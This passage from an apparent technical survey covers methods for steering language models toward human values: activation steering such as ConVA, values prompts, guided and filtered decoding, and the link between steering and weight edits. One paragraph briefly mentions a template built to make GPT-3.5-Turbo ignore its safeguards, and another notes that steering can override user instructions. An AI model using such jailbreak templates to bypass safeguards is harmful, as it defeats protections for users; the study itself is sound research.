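$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

where t is the token's position and α is the steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and Jin and colleagues add it at every token, including those of the prompt.

The best layer is usually near the middle. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they took the vector from layer 13 of the smaller model and added it at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it has less effect.

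ConVA steers at many layers, using each one where the classifier labels more than 90% of held-out texts correctly, except the model's last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues suspect that these final layers mainly arrange words. They also found that steering several layers worked consistently better than steering one.

High classifier accuracy doesn't guarantee that a layer is good for steering. On Phi-3.5-mini, Mittal and colleagues found that adding their vector at layer 16 improved on a values prompt alone, but adding it at layer 27, where a classifier performed best, did not. A layer can contain clear information about a value even if the rest of the model makes little use of that information.

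### Setting the strength

A fixed α shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whether or not the activation already reflects the value. ConVA instead calculates ε for each token, the smallest shift that raises the classifier's probability to a chosen target, P₀.

Moving the activation by ε along v raises the classifier's score, w·h + b, by ε‖w‖, because v is w divided by its own length. For the probability to equal P₀, the score has to equal log(P₀/(1 − P₀)). Setting the two equal and solving for ε gives

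$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose the classifier's weights have a norm of 2, the current score is −3 and the target probability is 0.9. At a score of −3, the classifier gives the value a probability of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.9 requires a score of about 2.2. The score must rise by 5.2, and each unit of push raises the score by 2, so the push is about 2.6. A token with a score of 1 needs a push of only about 0.6. A token with a score of 3 is already past the target and gets no push, whereas a fixed strength of 2.6 would raise its score to 8.2.

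The software repeats this calculation at each selected layer, using that layer's classifier. If a push at layer 12 has already raised the score at layer 13, the push at layer 13 is smaller.

The formula replaces a search for the best strength at every layer, but someone still has to choose P₀. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues set it between 0.88 for conformity and 0.975 for security. The range they give for P₀ extends to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which would require a push of almost 19 in the example above. The formula therefore gives the smallest push only for the chosen P₀. Reaching P₀ guarantees only that the classifier detects the value, so the answer may still fail to express it.

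### The gate

Many questions have nothing to do with the target value, and steering the answers to them can only do harm. ConVA therefore includes a gate, a separate classifier that scores how strongly the user's question involves the value. If the score is below a threshold, ConVA does not steer the model. The threshold needs tuning for each value, and on Llama-2-7b-chat it ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh similarly do not steer when a language model marks none of the 19 values as relevant to the question.

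Jin and colleagues measured the gate's benefit on questions meant to be unrelated to values. They used four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics, though the last seems an odd choice because it concerns values. The unsteered model scored 0.476. With steering but no gate, it scored 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With the gate, it scored 0.455.

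The gate recovers most of the loss by switching steering off, so it doesn't help with questions where steering stays on. For example, a question about whether to refuse a medical treatment involves the value of security but also requires accurate facts. The MMLU result suggests that accuracy could suffer there, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

Steering doesn't always do this much damage. When Panickssery and colleagues added vectors at a single layer of the larger Llama 2, without a gate, its MMLU score went from 0.63 to between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the vector. They had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. They consider the effect insignificant, though the worst vector removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

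### ConVA's results

Jin and colleagues tested each value on 100 questions written by GPT-4o. Each question presents a choice between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. For example, one asks whether Jacob should try to become his company's top salesperson instead of mentoring new employees. The main measure, the control success rate, is the share of answers that GPT-4o judges to favour the action that fits the target value. A second measure, the fluency rate, is the share of answers without obvious grammatical problems.

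On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA improved the control success rate by a relative average of 29.6%, and its fluency rate was at least 97% for every value. Three people also labelled the answers to 100 of the questions, ten for each value.

| Method | Control success rate, by labeller | Fluency rate, by labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 0.30, 0.40, 0.43 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Plain addition (CAA) | 0.49, 0.52, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.85 |
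| ConVA | 0.79, 0.87, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 |

The labellers' majority verdict on control matched GPT-4o's in 94% of cases, so the advantage doesn't depend on an automated judge. ConVA also led on most values in eight other models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The control success rate favors answers that take a side. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones, the unsteered model listed pros and cons, which counts as a failure. Part of ConVA's gain may therefore come from making the model more decisive. The role-play prompt was also a weak baseline. It says that the model has "a high level of hedonism", defines hedonism and includes the question, but has no instruction to base the advice on that value. The success rate also covers only the target value, so it can't detect whether steering affects other values.

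ConVA could also override instructions. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates the target value, steering succeeded about as often as it did without that instruction. This would suit a company that wants to prevent users from changing its assistant's values, but it would frustrate a user who had asked for a different perspective.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

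Jin and colleagues also compared ConVA with SFT on Llama-2-7b-chat. SFT's average score was 70.3% below ConVA's, the second-worst result of all the methods. They left SFT out of the experiments on other models, citing this result and the memory that training requires.

The training data probably explain much of the failure. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for ten epochs on FULCRA, the dataset of model answers scored on Schwartz's values. *Value FULCRA* (2023) describes each record as a prompt, a model's response and a label of −1, 0 or 1 for each of the ten values. In the test, the model must choose between two actions in a dilemma. FULCRA's records don't have that form, so training on them was unlikely to make the model better at choosing.

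ConVA's training data were much closer to the test than SFT's were. Its pairs show characters acting for or against a value, half of the pairs are questions, and GPT-4o wrote both the pairs and the test. Jin and colleagues point out that ConVA used no more data than SFT, but that does not control for how well the data suited the task.

Panickssery and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, training Llama 2 on the same questions that had produced their vectors. GPT-4 rated the models' open-ended answers for each of seven behaviours on a ten-point scale. SFT raised the score more than steering did for five of the seven. Willingness to accept correction, for example, rose from 2.82 to 4.70 with steering and to 6.49 with SFT. Steering raised sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from 0.58 to 1.26, while SFT intended to increase it reduced it to zero. The team hadn't optimised the training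 settings, so SFT might have done better still.

These behaviours aren't Schwartz values, but the result makes it hard to treat the fact that ConVA outperformed SFT as evidence about SFT in general. ConVA's comparison shows that a vector built from well-matched pairs can outperform an adapter trained on badly matched data.

### When the push is too strong

In the question about holidays, plain addition made the model favour tradition, but the answer twice spelled "holidays" as "holays". Such errors are typical of over-steering. The residual stream carries everything the model needs to choose its next token, including the topic, the grammar and the spelling of a half-finished word, and adding a strong enough value vector obscures this other information.

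The size of a push relative to the residual stream depends on the strength number, the vector's length and the stream's norm, which grows from layer to layer. A push of 2.6 along a unit vector is 13% of a stream with a norm of 20, but more than half of one with a norm of 5. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon (2026)*, which steers a story between calm and storm, therefore reports strength as a fraction of the stream's norm. The experiment covered fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at 28 layers. Strong pushes in the middle layers changed the text most effectively, but coherence fell as strength rose, so the best settings for control were close to those that spoiled the writing.

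The same trade-off appears in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering (2026)*, where the aim was to make a model ask seven kinds of question. For every kind, stronger steering brought the output closer to the target but lowered its score for fluency and format. The drop can be small at moderate strengths. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment (2026)* reports an average fluency of 4.16 out of 5 without steering and 3.98 with several values steered at once.

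Fluency scores can miss some of the damage steering does to text. *Steering at the Source (2026)* found that declines in knowledge and fluency didn't predict when steered text would lose its coherence. ConVA's fluency rate measures only grammar, so an answer that repeats the same grammatical sentence would pass. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built vectors in three ways from the same matched pairs and measured gibberish and repetition separately.

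| Direction | Strength | Gibberish | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ConVA's formula | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| First principal component | Fixed at 1.0 | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Mean difference | Fixed, 0.5 for most values | 11.9% | 15.3% |

ConVA's approach produced the least gibberish but the most repetition, so a single fluency figure can be misleading. The comparison can't separate the effects of direction and strength because both differ between rows.

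Accuracy may fall along with coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap (2026)*, which tests a related form of steering, the least coherent answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. The paper attributes this gap to steering disrupting the model's reasoning. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual answers was only about 0.3, and question difficulty could explain some of it, since harder questions could make answers both less coherent and less accurate.

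### Gentler ways to steer

One way to reduce repetition is to steer fewer tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token (2026)* adds the vector at a random subset of positions. On Gemma 2-2B, repetition and perplexity both rose with the share of tokens steered. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. But steering fewer tokens requires adding the vector at greater strength to each one, which offsets some of the benefit.

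Another approach is to control how far each activation moves, as ConVA does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* compares a uniform push with two methods that control the shift more closely, using each to steer Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. As the coefficient increased, the uniform push moved activations further from their original values and the text lost coherence. The two controlled methods kept the shift fairly constant.

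A value vector normally shifts thousands of coordinates. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these shifts are useless or harmful, so they steer fewer coordinates. They tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered with 70.52% accuracy without steering. Steering a whole attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention component, raised accuracy to 73.70%. Steering just one of that head's 128 coordinates raised it to 74.53%, and steering a combination of four raised it further. The single coordinate was the best of 32 they tried, so some of its small lead over the whole head may be luck. But steering other coordinates lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that a full vector mixes helpful and harmful changes.

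For each coordinate, AUSteer finds the share of contrast pairs in which the positive text has the higher activation and the share in which it has the lower one. It selects the coordinates with the most lopsided shares, up to 100 in total, and multiplies each one's activation instead of adding a constant. With the overall strength set to 1, a coordinate that was higher for the positive text in 90 of 100 pairs is multiplied by 1.9, and one that was lower in 80 of 100 is multiplied by 0.2. Editing individual neurons to control values works similarly.

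Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the whole vector but change the route. Their method, COAST, looks for a new activation x that has the same norm as the original h and a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST picks the one with the lowest

$$(x-h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (x-h)$$

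where Σ is the average of hh^⊤ over ordinary text. This matrix makes a change expensive in directions where the model's activations are usually large. Suppose one candidate moves the activation by 0.2 in a direction where the average squared activation is 16, and another moves it by 0.4 where that average is 1. The first costs 0.2² × 16 = 0.64 and the second 0.4² × 1 = 0.16, so COAST prefers the second, although it moves twice as far.

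On Gemma-2-9B-IT, plain addition reduced performance on other tasks by 10% to 20% when it steered successfully 30% to 40% of the time. At equal success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition, and it increased the resources needed to run the model by only 0.9% to 4%. Nguyen and colleagues measured success by how often an attack on the model worked, and Feng and colleagues mostly by accuracy on reasoning tasks. A dilemma between security and self-direction has no correct answer, so a test on values would need a measure such as the control success rate, alongside the accuracy of the facts in the answer.

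## Steering by prompt and by choice of words

Developers can steer a model's values without editing its activations, either with a values prompt or by reweighting the candidates for the next token. Prompting works on any model that accepts instructions, including those available only through an API, but reweighting requires access to the token probabilities.

### Scoring a values prompt

Models express some values without any prompting, so a test of a values prompt has to measure what the prompt adds. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) check for a value before and after the model replies. For each of 1,000 conversations from the Commonsense-Dialogues dataset, a classifier judged whether the last two turns expressed a given Schwartz value. A language model then wrote the next turn, and the classifier judged that reply together with the turn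 before it.

Each conversation falls into one of four groups. The value may be gained (G), retained (R), lost (L) or absent both before and after (N). The prompt's score for that value is

$$S = G + R - L - \tfrac{1}{2}N$$

rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. Absence costs less than loss because some values don't suit some conversations.

Abbo and Belpaeme chose Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, whose makers left out the usual moral guardrails, because guardrails might interfere with the test. They used a neutral prompt requesting a short response and a values prompt requesting one that aligned with a named value. For security, the neutral prompt produced 279 gains, 250 retentions, 71 losses and 400 absences, which gives a score of 258, or 0.55 after rescaling. The values prompt raised the rescaled score to 0.88. Across all ten values, the average rose from 0.57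 to 0.83.

| Value | Replies expressing it, neutral prompt | Replies expressing it, values prompt | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 367 | 842 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Hedonism | 468 | 847 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Security | 529 | 876 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Universalism | 789 | 925 | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Conformity | 412 | 514 | 0.44 to 0.54 |

These gains look much larger than the 0.19 points on a six-point scale that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's human raters reported for a values prompt. But the two studies measure different things, since a classifier can detect a value in a reply that expresses it only weakly. The classifier is also unreliable, at least for security, where it chose correctly between support, neutrality and opposition 51% of the time on its own test set. Guessing would achieve about 33%. The procedure checks only the target value, so it can't detect leakage into other values.

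### One instruction for several values

Steering a model toward several values with one prompt is harder, because the model may follow some and neglect the rest. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the instruction bottleneck. Its method searches for a better wording of the prompt without training the model.

PICACO starts from a simple instruction and 50 sample questions. The model answers the questions under the current instruction, and GPT-4o-mini judges how well each answer reflects each target value. PICACO keeps the ten best answers to each question, then tries new instructions and selects the one that makes the model most likely to produce answers like those. It repeats this cycle up to ten times. The model then uses the final instruction for any later question.

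The program ranks answers by a quantity of the form

$$\beta \sum_k \log q(v_k \mid x,y) \;-\; \log q(s \mid x,y)$$

where q(v_k | x, y) is the evaluator's estimate that answer y reflects value k. The second term penalises answers that copy the wording of the example texts, s, and β here sets the balance between the two terms. Adding logarithms favours balance between values. An answer with estimates of 0.9 for security and 0.1 for self-direction contributes log 0.09 ≈ −2.4, while one with 0.5 for each contributes log 0.25 ≈ −1.4, although both average 0.5.

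Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of four Schwartz values. Their Confucian set contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and their liberal set contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. For each set, GPT-4o scored the answers to 800 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. URIAL, one of the methods they compared, combines a handwritten instruction with example answers.

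| Instruction | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Confucian | GPT-3.5-Turbo, liberal | Llama-3.1-8B, Confucian | Llama-3.1-8B, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
| Plain list of values | 3.31 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| URIAL | 3.62 | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.03 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

A plain instruction barely helped, and on the Confucian set it did worse than no instruction. One reason may be that some answers named the values without addressing the question, and the researchers lowered the scores of irrelevant answers. Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier had no such penalty. PICACO's automated search improved on the plain instruction in all four columns, but on the Llama model the handwritten URIAL prompt did slightly better, so a good handwritten prompt can match an automated search.

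The plain instruction worked much better on o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, so the instruction bottleneck may matter less for today's models than these scores suggest.

### Asking for more or less of a value

A values prompt can also specify how strongly an answer should express a value, but checking the result requires a consistent scale. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found that when several language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. For each of 32 values, the researchers instead had language models compare up to 10,000 texts in pairs and judge which supported the value more, with about 30 rounds of comparison per text. A statistical model that extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings converted the results into scores from −10 to 10.

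To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five of these texts, chosen to span the scale, and repeats the ranking three times with different texts. This reduced disagreements over direction to 29%, which is still high. In pairwise comparisons, human judges agreed with the database's ordering 85.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then prompted ten models at four levels: strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects and strongly rejects. Stronger wording generally produced larger shifts, but the effect of the same wording varied greatly between models. Grok-4 and Gemma-3 shifted a lot in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 shifted little, and even a strong instruction to reject benevolence left them close to their usual answers. Security was high by default in many models, so prompts could lower it more easily than raise it. Conformity hardly shifted in either direction,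 which matches its small gain in Abbo and Belpaeme's test.

ValueFlow therefore calibrates the measurement rather than the prompt. A developer can learn how far "strongly values" shifts a given model on a given value, but the phrase's effect varies between models.

### Weights of 0.7 and 0.3

Suppose a user's profile gives security a weight of 0.7 and self-direction a weight of 0.3. A developer can put those numbers in a prompt, but the model may not balance its advice accordingly. Words such as "strongly" and "slightly" can express only a few levels of emphasis.

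Kim and colleagues tested this coarser version by asking for one value strongly and another slightly, then swapping the two. The measured shifts roughly followed the requested ratio when the values were similar, but when they were opposed, models tended to favour one at the other's expense. The example in the previous paragraph is one of the hard cases, because security and self-direction lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

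One reply is to give the prompt a numerical dial. In Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, the model calculates the next token's probabilities twice, once with an instruction (P₂) and once without it (P₁). The software then amplifies the difference:

$$\log P = \log P_2 + m\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

Before sampling, the method rescales the result to sum to 1. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "stay" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "leave" from 0.8 to 0.6. With m = 1, "stay" gets a weight of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and "leave" gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so after rescaling the probability of "stay" is 0.64. The same arithmetic could combine the effects of two values prompts in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, but Xia and Deng tested the method on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. GPT-4.1 both helped set the strength for each question and judged the results.

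Another reply is that the weights are less exact than they look. Kim and colleagues score each value on its own scale, so 6 for security and 6 for self-direction don't represent equal amounts. People's answers to value questionnaires also change somewhat from one sitting to the next. Steering strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 on two value vectors would have the same problem, because they set how hard each vector pushes, not how the answer balances the two values. The objection is strongest when a developer needs small, repeatable adjustments between opposed values, and it matters less when the aim is just to put security first.

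### When the user's message competes

The model reads a values prompt and a user's message as one text, and its attention draws on both. The user can therefore weaken the prompt without mentioning it. For example, a developer's instruction might put security first, and the user might then write three paragraphs about feeling trapped in an office and envying friends who left. Those paragraphs make self-direction more relevant to every sentence of the reply, while the instruction remains one line at the top. As the conversation grows, the model's earlier replies add more text that may favour either value.

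A user can also contradict the prompt directly, for example by writing "don't give me the cautious answer". Whether the model follows the user then depends on how post-training taught it to rank conflicting instructions. If the developer's values prompt counts as a default in the sense of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should follow the user. That is reasonable for personal advice, but it would be a problem for a company that needs the model to apply the same priorities in every conversation.

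Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment avoids both problems because their values instruction comes after the conversation and the model writes only one reply. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing override by wrapping questions in a template designed to make GPT-3.5-Turbo ignore its safeguards. They report that PICACO still made harmful answers less common. But PICACO had optimised its instruction with the same template in place, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would withstand an unfamiliar message.

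Activation steering applies its push again at each token, whatever the user has written, which may explain why ConVA could override contrary instructions.

### One step of guided decoding

Reweighting acts later than a prompt, after the model has proposed candidates for the next token. Suppose an answer to the question about leaving a secure job has reached "I think you should". The model proposes three tokens, and a predictor estimates the reward the finished answer would get with each one. Here the reward runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer fits someone who values self-direction.

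| Next token | Model's probability | Predicted reward | Weight at λ = 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| leave | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.46 |

Each weight is the model's probability multiplied by exp(λV), where V is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The software divides the weights by their total to get the new probabilities, then samples a token from them. "Leave" becomes the most likely choice, but the others remain possible.

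This is the formula for the optimum of preference training, applied to one token at a time, with λ in place of 1/β. The match is only approximate when V is an average. The exact optimum multiplies each token's probability by the average of exp(λr) over all possible continuations, where r is the final reward. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, so guided decoding at λ = 1 multiplies both probabilities by e ≈ 2.7, whereas the exact optimum multiplies the second by (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2.

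### Small models guiding large ones

An early system, described by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, uses two predictors. The first comes from a small model before and after DPO. The ratio between the two versions' probabilities indicates which tokens the training favoured:

$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

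If DPO doubled the small model's probability for "leave", this formula doubles the token's weight in the large model at λ = 1. SDA uses the same kind of ratio but gets it from an instruction instead of training.

The second predictor is a network that estimates the final reward from an unfinished answer. In the main experiments, the system generated four candidate continuations of 30 tokens, then kept and extended the two with the highest estimates. Liu and colleagues found that the ratio worked better for choosing tokens and this network for comparing longer passages.

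They tested the combination on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Guidance from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 19.5% to 26.5%, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's from 25.6% to 33.8%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the token-level ratio alone raised the rate only from 10.0% to 10.1%. Choosing between passages raised it to 13.8%, and the combination raised it to 16.5%.

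These gains are in general answer quality. They show that a small model can pass on what it learned from preferences to a larger one if both use the same token vocabulary, but they don't show control over a particular human value.

### Filtering instead of reweighting

Reweighting can change an answer that was already acceptable, because it alters the probabilities whenever the predicted rewards differ. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, 2026) try to change only answers that would otherwise be unsafe. For each candidate token, their predictor estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the unsteered model continues after that token. The software rejects tokens whose estimate falls below a threshold, c, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

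With the numbers from the job example and a threshold of 0.3, the filter would remove "stay" and rescale "wait" and "leave" to 0.6 and 0.4. If every token passed, the probabilities would not change. In practice, the program draws one token and accepts it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if they all fail.

The filter still intervenes on some safe answers, because an answer can look risky halfway through and end safely. If the predictor were perfect, the share of safe answers affected would be at most

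$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where p is the probability that the unsteered model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over safe answers. For prompts with p = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the limit is about 5%. For prompts with p = 0.6, it rises to 29%.

Real predictors make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They record the lowest estimate reached during each of several hundred safe answers, then choose the threshold so that only the permitted share of those answers would fall below it. This keeps the average rate of needless intervention within the limit on similar prompts even when the predictor is poor, although the filter then catches fewer unsafe answers.

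One experiment compared the filter with controlled decoding, which reweights tokens as in the earlier example. The table shows the share of harmless answers.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Reweighting | Filter | Permitted rate of needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |

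The filter's lead is clear only on PKU-SafeRLHF, since the other two gaps are within the margin of error. The permitted rates are also high, and a setting that may disturb 85% of safe answers is hardly selective, though the researchers also tested limits as low as 5%. Across the range of settings, the filter kept answers closer to the unsteered model's than the other methods did, and its answers were similarly helpful or more helpful.

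### Where the reward comes from

Guided decoding avoids tuning the large model but still needs a reward. Liu and colleagues got theirs from models trained on preference data, including UltraFeedback. Bhatia and colleagues found that the pairs in UltraFeedback rarely differ much in stance. A predictor trained on such pairs learns little about which values to favour, and using it at inference doesn't add that information.

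Instead of human preference pairs, Einbinder and colleagues used a language model to label answers as safe or unsafe according to a written definition. Its labels agreed with their own judgement on 256 of 280 examples. This replaced human annotation, but the predictor still needed 16 to 24 labelled answers to each of 5,000 prompts, at least 80,000 in total. It also uses the model's internal activations, so a different model would need a new predictor.

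SDA needs no trained predictor because it gets its signal from the model's response to an instruction, and that response depends on what the model learned in post-training. Methods that use a predictor need new labels or preference pairs for each new target, such as tradition, and usually have to train the predictor again. With a values prompt, the developer only has to change the name of the value.

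## Methods between steering and fine-tuning

A model's weights produce its activations, so a developer can make some changes either by steering or by editing the weights. Several methods combine features of steering and fine-tuning. Some train a value vector on the data that DPO uses, and others let a developer adjust the strength of fine-tuning.

### One change, two forms

Much of a transformer's computation consists of linear steps, which multiply an input h by a weight matrix W and sometimes add a constant vector b, called the bias. If a researcher adds a value vector v to the result with strength α, then

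$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

Steering with a fixed vector at every token therefore gives exactly the same output as changing the bias to b + αv.

A push that varies with the text corresponds to a change in W instead. Suppose the push always goes along a direction u, but its size depends on how far the activation points along another direction, a. Then

$$Wh + (a \cdot h)\,u = (W + u a^\top)\,h$$

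The added matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of *u*. If the vector *a* responds to mentions of money and *u* points towards security, the model gets a strong push towards security when the text is about savings and almost none when it is about the weather. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds eight such pushes, each with its own *a* and *u*.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses all these interventions as one formula with an adjustable multiplier. The table applies this formula to a matrix with 3,584 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the same size as one in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model.

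| Intervention | What it adds to the output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | The same vector at every token | 1,024 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter | Eight pushes that depend on the input | 36,864 |
| Retrained matrix | Any linear function of the input | 3,670,016 |

Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then varied the multiplier. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for two answers that differed on the target concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They used the ratio of the probabilities to measure the model's preference and their sum to measure its ability to write a valid answer.

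The three curves had similar shapes. Preference rose almost linearly and then flattened, while the ability to write valid answers peaked near a multiplier of zero and fell as the push grew in either direction. Turning a LoRA adapter up too far can therefore make text incoherent, just as too much activation steering can. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong pushes move activations out of the region the model learned to handle. Their formula for this usually fits the curves with an R² above 0.95, but the preference version has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit only weakly supports the explanation.

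Prompting may also fall between steering and fine-tuning. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence can be expressed mathematically as an implicit change to the weights.

### Where the equivalence stops

ConVA calculates a separate push for each token. The push simplifies to (c − v·h)v, where c is a constant. This is a fixed vector plus a rank-one linear function of h, so a fixed change to one layer's matrix and bias could reproduce the formula alone. But ConVA pushes only when c − v·h is positive, and its gate turns steering off for entire questions. Neither of these switches is linear in h, so no such fixed change can reproduce them.

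Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, examine the opposite question of whether steering can reproduce fine-tuning. In a feed-forward network, shifting a matrix W's input h by a small amount Δh changes its output by WΔh, and changing the matrix by a small amount ΔW changes its output by (ΔW)h. To a first approximation, the rest of the network responds to both output changes in the same way. Steering after the feed-forward network can also imitate changes to its last matrix, but steering before it can't. The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the change, so it may fail when training changes the weights a lot.

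They then tested a steering adapter that adds a learned linear function of the residual stream after every layer. Across six reasoning benchmarks and four models, its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full supervised fine-tuning, although it trained at most 0.04% as many parameters. It beat LoRA, which had about eleven times as many parameters, on the two smallest models, but LoRA did better on Qwen 3 4B.

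This adapter can respond differently to different inputs, which a fixed vector can't. When Adila and colleagues trained a single vector per layer, the average gap to full fine-tuning widened to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. On Qwen 3 4B, the gap was 11.8 points on ListOps, which involves long nested calculations. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the results are little evidence of how well a method steers a model towards a value, but they do show the accuracy lost by applying the same vector to every input.

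Fine-tuning a layer's weights and linearly editing its output also differ in a way that adding parameters doesn't remove. A layer outputs x + WF(x), where x is the incoming residual stream, W is the last matrix, and F is the part of the network before it. Fine-tuning W changes only the second term, whereas a linear edit to the output changes the sum. Suppose x is a single number and the layer computes x + max(x, 0), so it turns 3 into 6 and −3 into −3. The task requires 6 and −6. Reweighting the second term leaves −3 unchanged, and scaling the output can't double −3 without also doubling 6. Combining the two works, because removing the second term leaves x, which can then be doubled.

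Adila and colleagues therefore trained weight changes and a steering adapter together. Without constraints, the two learned much the same thing, so the researchers forced them into perpendicular directions. The constrained combination was the best method in three of nine comparisons and tied for best in two more, but it never led by more than 0.6 points. The theoretical difference had little practical effect on these tasks.

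Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work in the other direction and turn a LoRA adapter into a steering vector. They multiply the adapter by a coefficient s, measure how the residual stream starts to move as s rises from zero, and average that movement over many texts. If an adapter moved the stream by 3 units on texts about money and by 1 on an equal number of others, the vector would move it by 2 on both. The vector does not capture how the adapter's effect depends on context, or any curvature in that effect at higher values of s. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors, and their vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than those from existing steering methods.

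### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit

In November 2026 this algebra became the subject of a public dispute. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. The small model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, and originally scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score rose to 48.1%. The paper presented this as a new way to program neural networks, in which language models read and rewrite weights directly.

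Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replied in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra had reinvented activation steering. What Astra did supports them. Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that looped. It then took the mean difference in activations, as contrastive activation addition does.

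Astra then edited the last feed-forward matrix in layers 15 and 19. In each, it found the 64 columns that wrote most along the looping direction, u, and subtracted six times their component in that direction. If those columns would have written an amount c along u at some token, the edited layer computes

$$W'h = Wh - 6c\,u$$

The contribution changes from c to −5c, so it now pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. This is a rank-one change, which is equivalent to a push along a fixed direction, with a size that depends on the token. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that c in layer 15 averaged 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on text that finished, so the edit pushed harder on looping text.

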